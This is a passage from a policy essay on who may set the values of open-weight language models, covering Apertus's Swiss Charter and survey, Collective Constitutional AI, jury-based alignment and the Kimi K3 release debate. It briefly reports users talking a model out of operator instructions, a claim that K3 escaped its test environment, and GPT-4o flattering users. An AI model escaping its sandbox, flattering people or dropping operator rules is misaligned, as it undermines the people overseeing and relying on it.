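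The operator of a general chatbot can also give it written instructions, but users may talk the model out of following them. In one OpenAI test, a user tried to make the model say something the operator's instructions had forbidden. Gpt-oss-120b passed 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini. Operators can change a value in the instructions more easily than one in the weights, but users can apparently get around it more easily too.

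### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Another proposal replaces the written policy with votes. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, is concerned that a model will hold on to the values of its time after society has moved on. Repeating the whole of its training whenever opinions change would be expensive, so Freedman suggests a cheaper method:

1. Many people compare pairs of answers. From their choices, the developer works out a few dimensions on which people differ, and describes each person by how much they care about each one.
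2. When somebody asks a question, the model drafts several answers. A jury of simulated people, based on these descriptions, ranks the drafts, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. When opinions change, the developer asks new people a small number of the old questions and adds them to the jury. It doesn't retrain the model or work out new dimensions.

Freedman tried this with six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and respect for authority. Write *p*ₖ for how much a person values concern *k*, and *a*ₖ for how strongly an answer supports it. The person's score for the answer is

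*p*₁*a*₁ + *p*₂*a*₂ + … + *p*₆*a*₆

If a juror values care at 1 and authority at −0.5, an answer that supports care at 2, authority at 1 and nothing else scores (1 × 2) + (−0.5 × 1) = 1.5. Each juror ranks the answers by these scores.

Nobody can survey people from the future, so Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, setting the typical values of each period by hand. The method could estimate their values from a few comparisons well enough to put 86 to 91% of pairs of answers in the right order. Juries of 30 then voted on ten possible answers to each of three questions. These were the usual winners on gender equality:

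| Jury | Plurality or instant runoff | Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| 16th century | Answer 6 | Answer 6 |
| 20th century | Answer 8 | Answer 8 |
| 21st century | Answer 3 | Answer 3 |
| Equal numbers from each | Answer 6 | Answer 8 |

Plurality and instant runoff depend heavily on first choices. Borda gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland counts how many other answers each one would beat head to head. When a jury came from a single century, the voting rule made no difference on gender equality. With the mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff usually chose the 16th century's favourite, while Borda and Copeland usually chose the 20th century's. The same thing happened on marriage. Whoever picked the voting rule could largely decide which century won. The random selection of jurors also mattered, since each of the mixed-jury winners on gender equality won in only 55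 to 67% of 200 random juries.

Freedman also works out how far a jury can fall behind public opinion. Suppose it includes people from the last *ω* surveys and opinion moves by at most *δ* between one survey and the next. Relying on older jurors then adds an error of at most

(*ω* − 1)*δ*/2

That is 2*δ* for five surveys and 5*δ* for eleven. Using fewer surveys keeps the jury up to date but makes it smaller and probably less representative. Estimating each juror's values adds further error, as does sampling.

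The experiment shows how the method works, but it involved no real jurors, so it can't show that people would accept the results. The method also leaves some choices with the developer. The jury can vote only on answers the model has drafted, and if people come to care about something the original dimensions don't capture, the new jurors can't properly express it.

For open-weight models, the main advantage is that updates are small. Someone with a copy could install a new jury for far less than Perplexity spent retraining R1. But they don't have to, and because the jury works outside the model, they could also run the model without one or fill the jury with people who agree with them.

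### Who writes the policy, and who sets the default

A developer needs less public backing for a contested rule if the rule is kept outside the weights, because people who disagree can replace it without retraining the model. If a school writes its own policy on how a model should discuss religion, parents who object to the policy have a complaint against the school, not the developer.

But whoever writes the policy still needs the right to do so. A school is closer to its pupils than OpenAI is, and a public school usually answers to elected officials. A government that wants a chatbot to repeat its position on Taiwan is more worrying, and an editable policy lets it do this without retraining the model. A jury can hide the same problem. Freedman warns that if no outsider has a say in choosing the jurors, questions and voting rule, "the appearance of democratic legitimacy could mask unrepresentative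 outcomes".

Many people will never write a policy. If nine schools in ten leave the settings alone, the developer has in effect chosen for those nine. OpenAI acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful". A general chatbot can't avoid this problem, though gpt-oss-safeguard largely does because it has no rules to apply until somebody supplies them.

OpenAI has suggested that it might one day define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective. A developer could then ask people to pick one before they use the model, which would be much easier for them than writing a policy. The developer would still have to decide which perspectives to offer, and would need public backing for that list before releasing a model with those defaults that it can't recall.

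## Apertus: public input on values before an open release

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the Apertus family of language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it with open weights on 2 September 2025. They also published the training data and code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) describes Apertus as a big step towards public AI, meaning models that public bodies build as an alternative to corporate ones.

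One argument for public involvement is that AI companies are unelected and work for their shareholders. ETH Zurich and EPFL have no shareholders, but their researchers are also unelected. The researchers did ask some Swiss residents about the values they planned to build into Apertus.

### From a charter to a score

The developers wrote down those values in the Swiss AI Charter, whose eleven articles cover matters such as accuracy, respect, preventing harm and keeping humans in control. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, explain that the Charter draws on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. They used it in preference training, for questions whose answers depend on a person's ideology:

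1. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted a large set of prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. With some additions from other datasets, this produced 72,698 controversial prompts. A ready-made scoring model dealt with the other 380,537.
2. Several models, including an early version of Apertus, wrote answers to the controversial prompts.
3. Qwen3-32B read the whole Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the principles. Its instructions told it to reply with a number and not to think or explain.
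4. The developers trained Apertus to give answers more like the ones that scored well.

In the third step, the developers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by how likely Qwen3-32B was to give each one. If 7 and 8 were each 50% likely, the answer scored 7.5. In the fourth step, they compared each score with the scores of ten answers that Apertus had generated for the same prompt. An answer that scored at least as high as nine of the ten received a reward of 0.9.

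So the Charter did shape the weights, but only as Qwen3-32B understood it.

### What 97.3% agreement means

The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and through a research laboratory at ETH Zurich. Participants read the eleven articles in random order, each presented as a "hypothetical principle" for a chatbot "(like ChatGPT)". For each article, they answered the question "to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" by choosing one of five answers, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

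Leaving out neutral answers, Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, but the published figures for the eleven articles average 96.4%. The least popular article, at 92.6%, tells the model not to give the kind of advice that requires a licensed doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. With neutral answers included in the total, about 91% of responses were favourable, so support was overwhelming on any of these measures.

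The team concluded that the Charter "captures shared Swiss values", which is more than the survey can show. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be accurate and polite, so a charter from an American or Chinese company might have scored just as well. To find out whether these values were distinctively Swiss, the team would have needed to test rival principles or survey people in other countries about the same ones.

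The survey also gave people no way to reject part of an article. Article 7, on collective decisions, has eight clauses. Under two of them, the model should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts. Those are political positions, and someone who wants rapid national action on climate change might object to both. But they could only rate the article as a whole, including its clause on acknowledging different viewpoints.

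People also didn't have to choose between principles. In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance and put the one on facts and reasoning first, but a ranking doesn't settle hard cases. Under the Charter, the model should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking contested partisan positions. On abortion, each side thinks it is defending a fundamental right, so two people could both give that article the top rating and want opposite answers from the model.

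The survey's mention of ChatGPT also encouraged people to think of a hosted model, whose provider can correct a mistake. Respondents weren't asked whether the developers should put these principles into weights that nobody could recall. The Charter itself includes a presumption against "actions leading to irreversible consequences".

Finally, people approved a text without seeing how the model would behave. The article on preventing harm, which warns against reinforcing harmful stereotypes, received 98.9% agreement. Yet when journalists asked Apertus to imagine a cleaner with three children who loves cooking, it described a 40-year-old Puerto Rican woman called Maria Rodriguez. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* reports that one of the main developers told the journalists the first version had not specifically addressed gender inclusivity. Two or three replies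 can't show how often this happens, but they show why agreeing with a principle doesn't mean approving how the model behaves.

### Alibaba's model as the judge

Since the Charter is so general, much depended on how Qwen3-32B applied it. Qwen3-32B has built-in values, and Ito and Takaguchi found signs of Chinese censorship in some Japanese models built on Qwen. That doesn't mean Apertus learned Chinese positions, because Qwen3-32B was given the full Charter and only scored answers, and Apertus wasn't built on its weights. But if Qwen3-32B treated China's official position on Taiwan as neutral, it could have rewarded that position as consistent with Swiss neutrality.

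The developers tested the judge, Qwen3-32B, by having it make a good answer worse step by step and checking whether it could rank the versions correctly. This shows that it can identify answers it has made worse itself, but can't show that its judgments of neutrality match those of Swiss residents.

Sorting the prompts was also uncertain. Volunteers from the two universities labelled 800 prompts by hand, and the best automatic method agreed with them 73% of the time. The volunteers themselves were unanimous on only 52% of the prompts. A question that one person considers political and another considers factual may therefore never have reached the Charter.

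By spring 2026 the developers were describing a broader panel of judges. In the talk *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says a diverse set of open-weight models scores answers against the Charter "without direct human feedback". Using several judges makes Apertus less dependent on Alibaba's outlook. Schlag also says the Charter reflects "our current view" of how AI should behave, which is more accurate than calling it the view of the Swiss public.

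### Downloads abroad and a promised consultation

People had downloaded Apertus more than 2.7 million times by the time of Schlag's talk, and more than four million times by September 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but they can come from anywhere. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that the project's community manager knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived versions. AI Singapore made one of these versions, adapting Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. The developers could not have learned what people in Indonesia or Vietnam thought of the Charter from a survey of Switzerland, however well it was done.

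But Apertus is unusually easy to revise. The developers published their training data and scripts, along with a version of the model from before they taught it to follow instructions or applied the Charter. Someone who dislikes the Charter can write another and repeat the later stages of training from that version. That still takes skill and money, but it is much easier than what Perplexity had to do with DeepSeek R1. The developers therefore have a good argument that they needed less public backing than a company that publishes only a finished model.

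The political scientist Ning Wang is more worried about such changes. In *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview with the Swiss academy SATW, Wang calls every adaptation a possible point of "ethical drift" and wants governance to extend to each new use of the model. This is reasonable for widely shared safeguards, but drift may be the remedy for contested values, because it lets people in Singapore drop a Swiss preference for decentralised solutions that they had no part in choosing.

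The Charter's preamble says it will adapt through "participatory refinement", and Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote that the Swiss AI Initiative planned to open the Charter to other institutions and communities through a democratic process. The next version of the model, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) announced that it incorporated feedback from the first release and had new abilities such as understanding images, but they did not mention any consultation on values. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), by Public AI, the model's official international host, adds that the new version more closely follows the Charter, now called the Apertus Charter, but doesn't mention a consultation either.

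The developers would have had good reason to publicize the wider consultation if it had taken place, so they probably strengthened the Charter's influence on the model before giving the public the promised chance to revise it. The Charter's new name at least no longer suggests that the text represents Switzerland.

In its model card, *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative urges users to download new weights every six months, mainly so that the developers can act on requests to delete personal data. If users chose to update, a better Charter could gradually replace the old one.

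### Two procedures for models that can be changed

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write the principles. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Participants used Polis, an online tool for finding points of agreement in a large group, to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes.

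The organisers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. To choose among them, they had software divide participants into groups that tended to vote alike. There turned out to be two. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed, multiplied by the share of the second:

*P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

A large group can't get a principle adopted by outvoting a small one. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 95% of A and half of B support a statement, 81.5% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. That is below the cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would fail.

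Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their principles. One used the public's principles and the other used the company's existing ones, about half of which overlapped with the public's. Huang and colleagues found the two about equally good at mathematics and language. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, which its principles mentioned. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the other refused to answer.

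So public input changed a model, apparently without making it worse. It had little effect on the model's politics. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other, although the public's model declined to give political opinions more often. The organisers also chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

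In OpenAI's collective alignment exercise of August 2025, people ranked answers instead of rating principles. Ranking answers deals with trade-offs better, because each answer already reflects one. The 80% agreement with the Model Spec isn't comparable with the 97.3% for Apertus, since OpenAI chose difficult questions and measured agreement differently. But disagreement is easier to find when people see actual answers, and disagreements are what a developer most needs to know about.

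| | Apertus | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer recall the model? | No | Yes | Yes, for its hosted models |
| People consulted | 163 Swiss residents | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 people |
| What they did | Rated finished articles | Voted on principles and proposed their own | Ranked answers |
| Reported effect | No change to the Charter | Supplied the principles for one of two experimental models | Some changes promised for the next Model Spec |

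Apertus, which cannot be recalled after release, therefore had the weakest procedure of the three. Its procedure included the fewest people and gave them the least influence, though its whole process was more open than that of OpenAI, which did not publish gpt-oss's training data. None of the three procedures let participants stop a release.

Apertus's small user base partly excuses its team's modest procedure for public input. Many more people use ChatGPT, and few have to rely on Apertus, whose first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch, one Swiss AI company told Swissinfo. If irreversibility is only one of several reasons to demand public backing, the team's procedure may have been roughly proportionate, and OpenAI's may have fallen further short of what ChatGPT needed.

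### Whether public input confers legitimacy

All this assumes that a better consultation would have given the developers more right to choose. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine that assumption and find it harder to defend than its supporters usually suppose. The argument they reconstruct runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove whose are correct.
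2. A model's built-in values can restrict what its users are able to do.
3. Restricting people needs a justification, and the developer can't supply one by proving that its values are right.
4. If everyone affected has a say in the values, their participation supplies the missing justification.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner isn't coercing them if they can easily use another assistant or go to a shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. It would be different if everyone had to shop through that assistant. On this view, a good supply of models with different values would achieve much of what public input is meant to achieve.

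That helps Apertus, which has plenty of competitors, but it helps less where somebody else picks the model. The migration office in the Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate personal documents. A translator into Italian often has to decide whether an unnamed doctor is a man or a woman. An applicant can't ask the office to use a different model, and may not have a vote in Ticino.

The fourth step faces two objections. One is that the rules of the consultation themselves contain values. A free and equal vote assumes that everyone's opinion should count equally, and somebody has to decide that before anyone votes. If those rules need public approval too, the process can never start. In practice, a developer can begin with rules that people already accept. The Swiss have long experience of referendums, so a Swiss developer could borrow referendum rules with some confidence, but a developer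 that wants to consult the whole world has no equally accepted rules to borrow.

The other is that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to tell a model how to behave. Someone then has to fill in the details, which may again restrict people without their agreement. Something like this happened with Apertus, where nearly everyone approved the Charter and Qwen3-32B filled in the details.

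Experts can also address moral disagreement without a vote by estimating how likely each moral view is to be right and choosing the option that does best on average. If a policy is worth 10 on a view with a 60% chance of being right and −20 on one with a 40% chance, its expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, so they would reject it. This gives weight to minority views even when the minority is small. But somebody has to choose these probabilities, and people who disagree about abortion will disagree about them too.

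A defender of public input could say instead that crowds tend to get things right. Condorcet's jury theorem partly supports this. If each of 163 people independently has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 10% if each person's chance is 45%. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which the first step of the argument said nobody could prove. A developer could apply the theorem equally well to a panel of experts.

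People's existing opinions may also be prejudiced or ill-informed, and a model that copied them would spread the prejudice. That is a good reason not to train a model on whatever people say or click. It is a weaker objection to asking them what principles a model should follow, because people can endorse a standard they don't always live up to. On this point the Apertus survey was better designed than the thumbs-up ratings that led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

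Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and adding safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable. That seems right, but they don't discuss one condition. Taking part can give people a reason to accept a result they dislike only if their input could have changed it. As far as the published account shows, the 163 respondents' input could not have. Their answers are useful evidence that the Charter is inoffensive, but they hardly strengthen the developers' right to choose the model's values.

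### What a stronger procedure would need

EPFL has already shown how to recruit a more representative group. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met in November 2025, two months after the first Apertus release. Letters went to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 of them at random, weighting the draw to bring the group's makeup closer to the population's.

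Only about one in 40 people invited had volunteered, and the volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The weighted draw corrected much of the difference in education and a little of the difference in politics. The result was still far better than a paid online panel, because people had time to question experts and argue with each other.

The assembly made 20 proposals, one of which asked for lasting public funding for AI research, including at EPFL and for Apertus. Its published report doesn't mention any review of the Charter. EPFL hosted 40 informed citizens for four days but apparently never asked them what values its model should have. It would have been better for an independent body to convene them for that purpose, because an EPFL professor had helped instruct the assembly that proposed funding EPFL.

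Random selection can miss small groups. About one Swiss resident in 200 has Romansh as a main language, and a random sample of 163 people has a 44% chance of including none of them. Romansh speakers have a particular interest in Apertus because few other developers have made much effort with their language. A stronger procedure would reserve places for small groups. For a model promoted worldwide, it would also hold sessions in some of the other countries where the developers expect people to use it. Consulting everyone affected is impossible, as the debate over gene drives showed.

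The participants would also need real alternatives. The developers could train two or three versions of a model that differ only in their principles, as Anthropic did, and show people how each one answers questions about abortion, immigration or religion. Participants should also be able to choose to leave an issue to whoever deploys the model, or to have the developers host the model for a time instead of publishing its weights. To judge that last choice, they need to be told that publishing the weights can't be undone.

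The scoring rule from Collective Constitutional AI is a good start for protecting minorities, but its effect depends on how many groups the organisers recognise. With two groups that agree equally, a principle passes if about 85% of each support it. With ten such groups and the same cut-off, it needs about 97% of each. Recognising few groups means small minorities are counted within larger ones, while recognising many means only platitudes pass. A sensible compromise might be to require broad support across groups for any contested value that goes into the weights, and to leave the rest to instructions that users can edit.

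The participants must also be able to change or stop the release. Wang makes a similar point about development teams in SATW's interview, saying that inclusion means little without a share in the decisions. A developer could commit in advance to rewriting any principle that fell below a stated level of support, and to holding back the weights until the same group had seen the revised model's answers. Without such a commitment, it can cite 97% support as approval but leave a principle unchanged when support is only 60%.

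Giving the assembly unlimited power to stop a release would bring back the problem of the veto. The assembly could instead have the power to delay publication for, say, six months, and to extend the delay only by a two-thirds vote. Meanwhile, the developer could host the model and give the assembly evidence of how people used it.

An open-weight developer would have to convene the group before release, and the preparation might add several months. The delay would be a real disadvantage for a model already behind its competitors, but a modest one for institutions that spent three months training the larger version of Apertus on up to 4,096 processors. They plan to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, according to Swissinfo, so they still have time to hold the promised consultation first.

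## Kimi K3: when many developers can each release alone

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had done before. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. So for eleven days people could try K3 while Moonshot could still change it.

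In the United States, the debate at the time was over whether to restrict Chinese open models at all. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build K3, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it suspected of copying American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

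The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed a little late. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that publishing weights lets many more people find flaws and develop safeguards.

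Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or criminals from using them. But he also pointed out that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities.

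The administration instead set up a voluntary safety review and has disclosed little about it. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). MacCarthy thinks this makes no sense, because open models can misbehave just as closed ones do. Cybersecurity researchers say K3 itself escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system. By mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their makers on its main trade blacklist (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026). It was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases.

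### What Beijing might do

China's government was meanwhile considering its own restrictions. In early July its Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their best models, including barring public release, according to a Reuters report that CNAS cites. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* adds that foreigners might lose the right to download weights but could still use the models as a hosted service.

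The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech that also called for better control of AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing had not yet decided how to treat open-weight models. Officials could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so they presumably thought the risk acceptable. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to allow the free release of basic models, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country.

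On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access to models that stay on the provider's computers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the strongest general models as a main target. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports an outright ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

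Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download while the proposal was still a draft (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). The Straits Times commentary *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Fedasiuk had already predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that the country's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable.

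If that happens, someone will be able to recall the strongest Chinese models, but people abroad will have less control over the values in them. They will no longer be able to retrain the models themselves, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek R1, and the provider will answer to a government they cannot vote out. Copies of K3 will stay in circulation whatever Beijing decides.

### The unilateralist's curse

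Without such controls, each developer decides for itself whether to publish. This can go wrong even if every developer means well, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

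Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that *n* developers each have one. If each wrongly judges release acceptable with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each developer has a 5% chance of making the mistake (*p* = 0.05), the probability of a release is about 40% with 10 developers and about 64% with 20. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or careless. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every developer wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

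The formula also assumes that developers' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers read the same research and often use the same tests, so they are likely to miss the same dangers. Suppose that one time in ten the shared evidence is misleading and each developer errs with probability 0.41, while the rest of the time each errs with probability 0.01. The average is still 0.05, but the chance that at least one of 20 developers releases the model falls from 64% to about 26%. Competition has the opposite effect, because if all 20 want to publish before their rivals, *p* is likely to be higher than 0.05.

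### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Developers could start by sharing their evidence, but they may still disagree afterwards.

Each developer could also allow for its decision mattering only when all the others have decided against release, which suggests that it is being too optimistic. In one calculation, the developers' errors are typically about one point, and the true value of release varies around zero by about the same amount. A developer deciding alone should then publish whenever its estimate is above zero. If two developers could publish, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. A developer might also keep its own opinion but hold back because most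 of the others would.

The same curse works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. The table assumes 20 developers who each misjudge a model 5% of the time, whether it is good or bad.

| Rule | A harmful model comes out | A beneficial model stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may publish | 64% | Almost never |
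| A majority must agree | Almost never | Almost never |
| All 20 must agree | Almost never | 64% |

So the same mathematics that shows why unilateral release is dangerous is also a reason not to give everyone a veto, as Esvelt's condition for gene drives would. A majority vote does much better than either rule, though its advantage is smaller if the developers make the same mistakes.

Critics doubt that deferring to a group has worked well in practice. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Groups have often been wrong about the people who defied them. A group of 20 AI companies would also be a poor stand-in for the public.

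### The curse and contested values

The argument assumes that the effect of an action is the same whoever takes it. This is roughly true of dangerous knowledge. If a novice could learn to make a virus from any of five models, the first one published would do most of the damage.

Values differ from one developer's model to the next, so one bad release does not give every model bad values. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of choosing values badly, on average one will, and people can use the other 19 models instead.

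Later evidence also can't show that a developer was wrong about a contested value, as it might about a danger. More independent publishers are often an advantage for such values, because they give people more to choose from. A duty to defer to the group would reduce that choice. For example, a university that wanted to publish a model for a small religious community might have to hold it back because most large companies disliked its outlook.

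Something like the curse could still arise if one model became hard to avoid, because the first developer to reach that position would set the values for nearly everyone. But the harm would come from the model's dominance, so a supply of good alternatives would do more to prevent it than a rule against releasing alone.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Many developers say that restraint is pointless because others will publish if they don't. The formula partly supports this. If one of the 20 developers promises never to publish, the chance that a harmful model comes out falls only from 64.2% to 62.3%.

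On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. An article in Lawfare calls these releases a deliberate response to American policy. But the order can have changed only the timing and advertising of GLM-5.2, not the decision to build it, because a large model takes much longer than a day to train.

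*Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only makes some people look elsewhere for it. For capabilities, even a delay may be useful. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. Software companies could use those months to repair the flaws such a model would find.

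The objection is weaker in one way when applied to values, as the case of GPT-2 suggested. A developer that holds back a model with badly chosen values prevents a release that its competitors would not have made anyway.

If a developer delays a release to consult the public, the people who would have used its model will probably use another one, which may be worse. Suppose a careful developer's model would have a million users and would give 2% of them a seriously unfair account of their beliefs. Six months of consultation would reduce this to 1%. A rival model, whose maker consulted nobody, gives such an account to 6% of its users. If half the users switch to the rival during the delay and never switch back, 35,000 people get an unfair account, compared with 20,000 if the developer had released at once. In this example, consultation does more good than harm only if fewer than one user in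 five switches.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that US rules penalising open models would leave leadership in them to other countries. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that the Communist Party's control of information spreads as people around the world adopt Chinese models. If so, a rule that delayed only conscientious developers could leave more people using models whose values were chosen by the least accountable developers.

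This is a good reason to keep consultations short, or to start them before training ends. But it doesn't answer the complaint about legitimacy. A better-behaved company doesn't gain the right to impose its values on people without asking them just because a rival will. It may still be right for the company to publish, just as a person may be right to take charge in an emergency, but it should then ask for people's views as soon as it can and allow for changes.

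### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that governments should normally let developers publish. Each company should answer for what it controls. The developer controls training and release, and whoever builds a product with the model controls what it can do there. A government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

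1. Would publishing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people already have?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, instead of moving access to another country or another website?

Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable. He had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he expected one to eventually.

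The test suits dangerous capabilities, and its second question covers what others will publish, which some developers and governments ignore. K3 might not qualify on either question. According to Webster, American and British government evaluators rated recent top Chinese models significantly behind in hacking ability. Other strong open models were also already available.

The test gives almost the opposite result when applied to values. The answer to the first question is nearly always no, because a model's opinions on immigration, for example, won't cause mass casualties. The answer to the second is more often yes, because blocking a model would keep its particular values out of circulation. By Buytaert's standard, no government should block a model over contested values. That seems right, since few people would want officials to have that power over opinions.

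A test for values would have to lead to something milder than a ban. The conditions might be that many people will depend on the model without having chosen it, and that they couldn't easily get one with different values. If a model meets both, the developer should have to consult those people before publishing it. A model for a language with few speakers could meet both conditions, while K3, which has plenty of competitors, might meet neither.

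### What governments can withdraw

Governments have more power over hosted models than over published ones. The Commerce Department's order cut off access to Fable 5 everywhere within days, and because Anthropic still had the model, it could restore access after the government reversed its decision. No order could have cut off or restored access to GLM-5.2 in this way, because that model was published.

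Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and a provider that refuses can be fined. A company that hosts its model can comply fully, but one that has published the weights can only delete its own files and stop offering the model in Europe. A recital in the Act says that early notice to the Commission is especially important when developers of the most powerful models plan an open release, because compliance may be harder to secure afterwards.

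The Act might apply to some built-in values. It requires the makers of the most powerful models to reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could perhaps act against a model that treated an ethnic minority unfairly in millions of conversations. But it would be acting because of the harm, and a company that chose inoffensive values without asking anyone would not have broken any rule.

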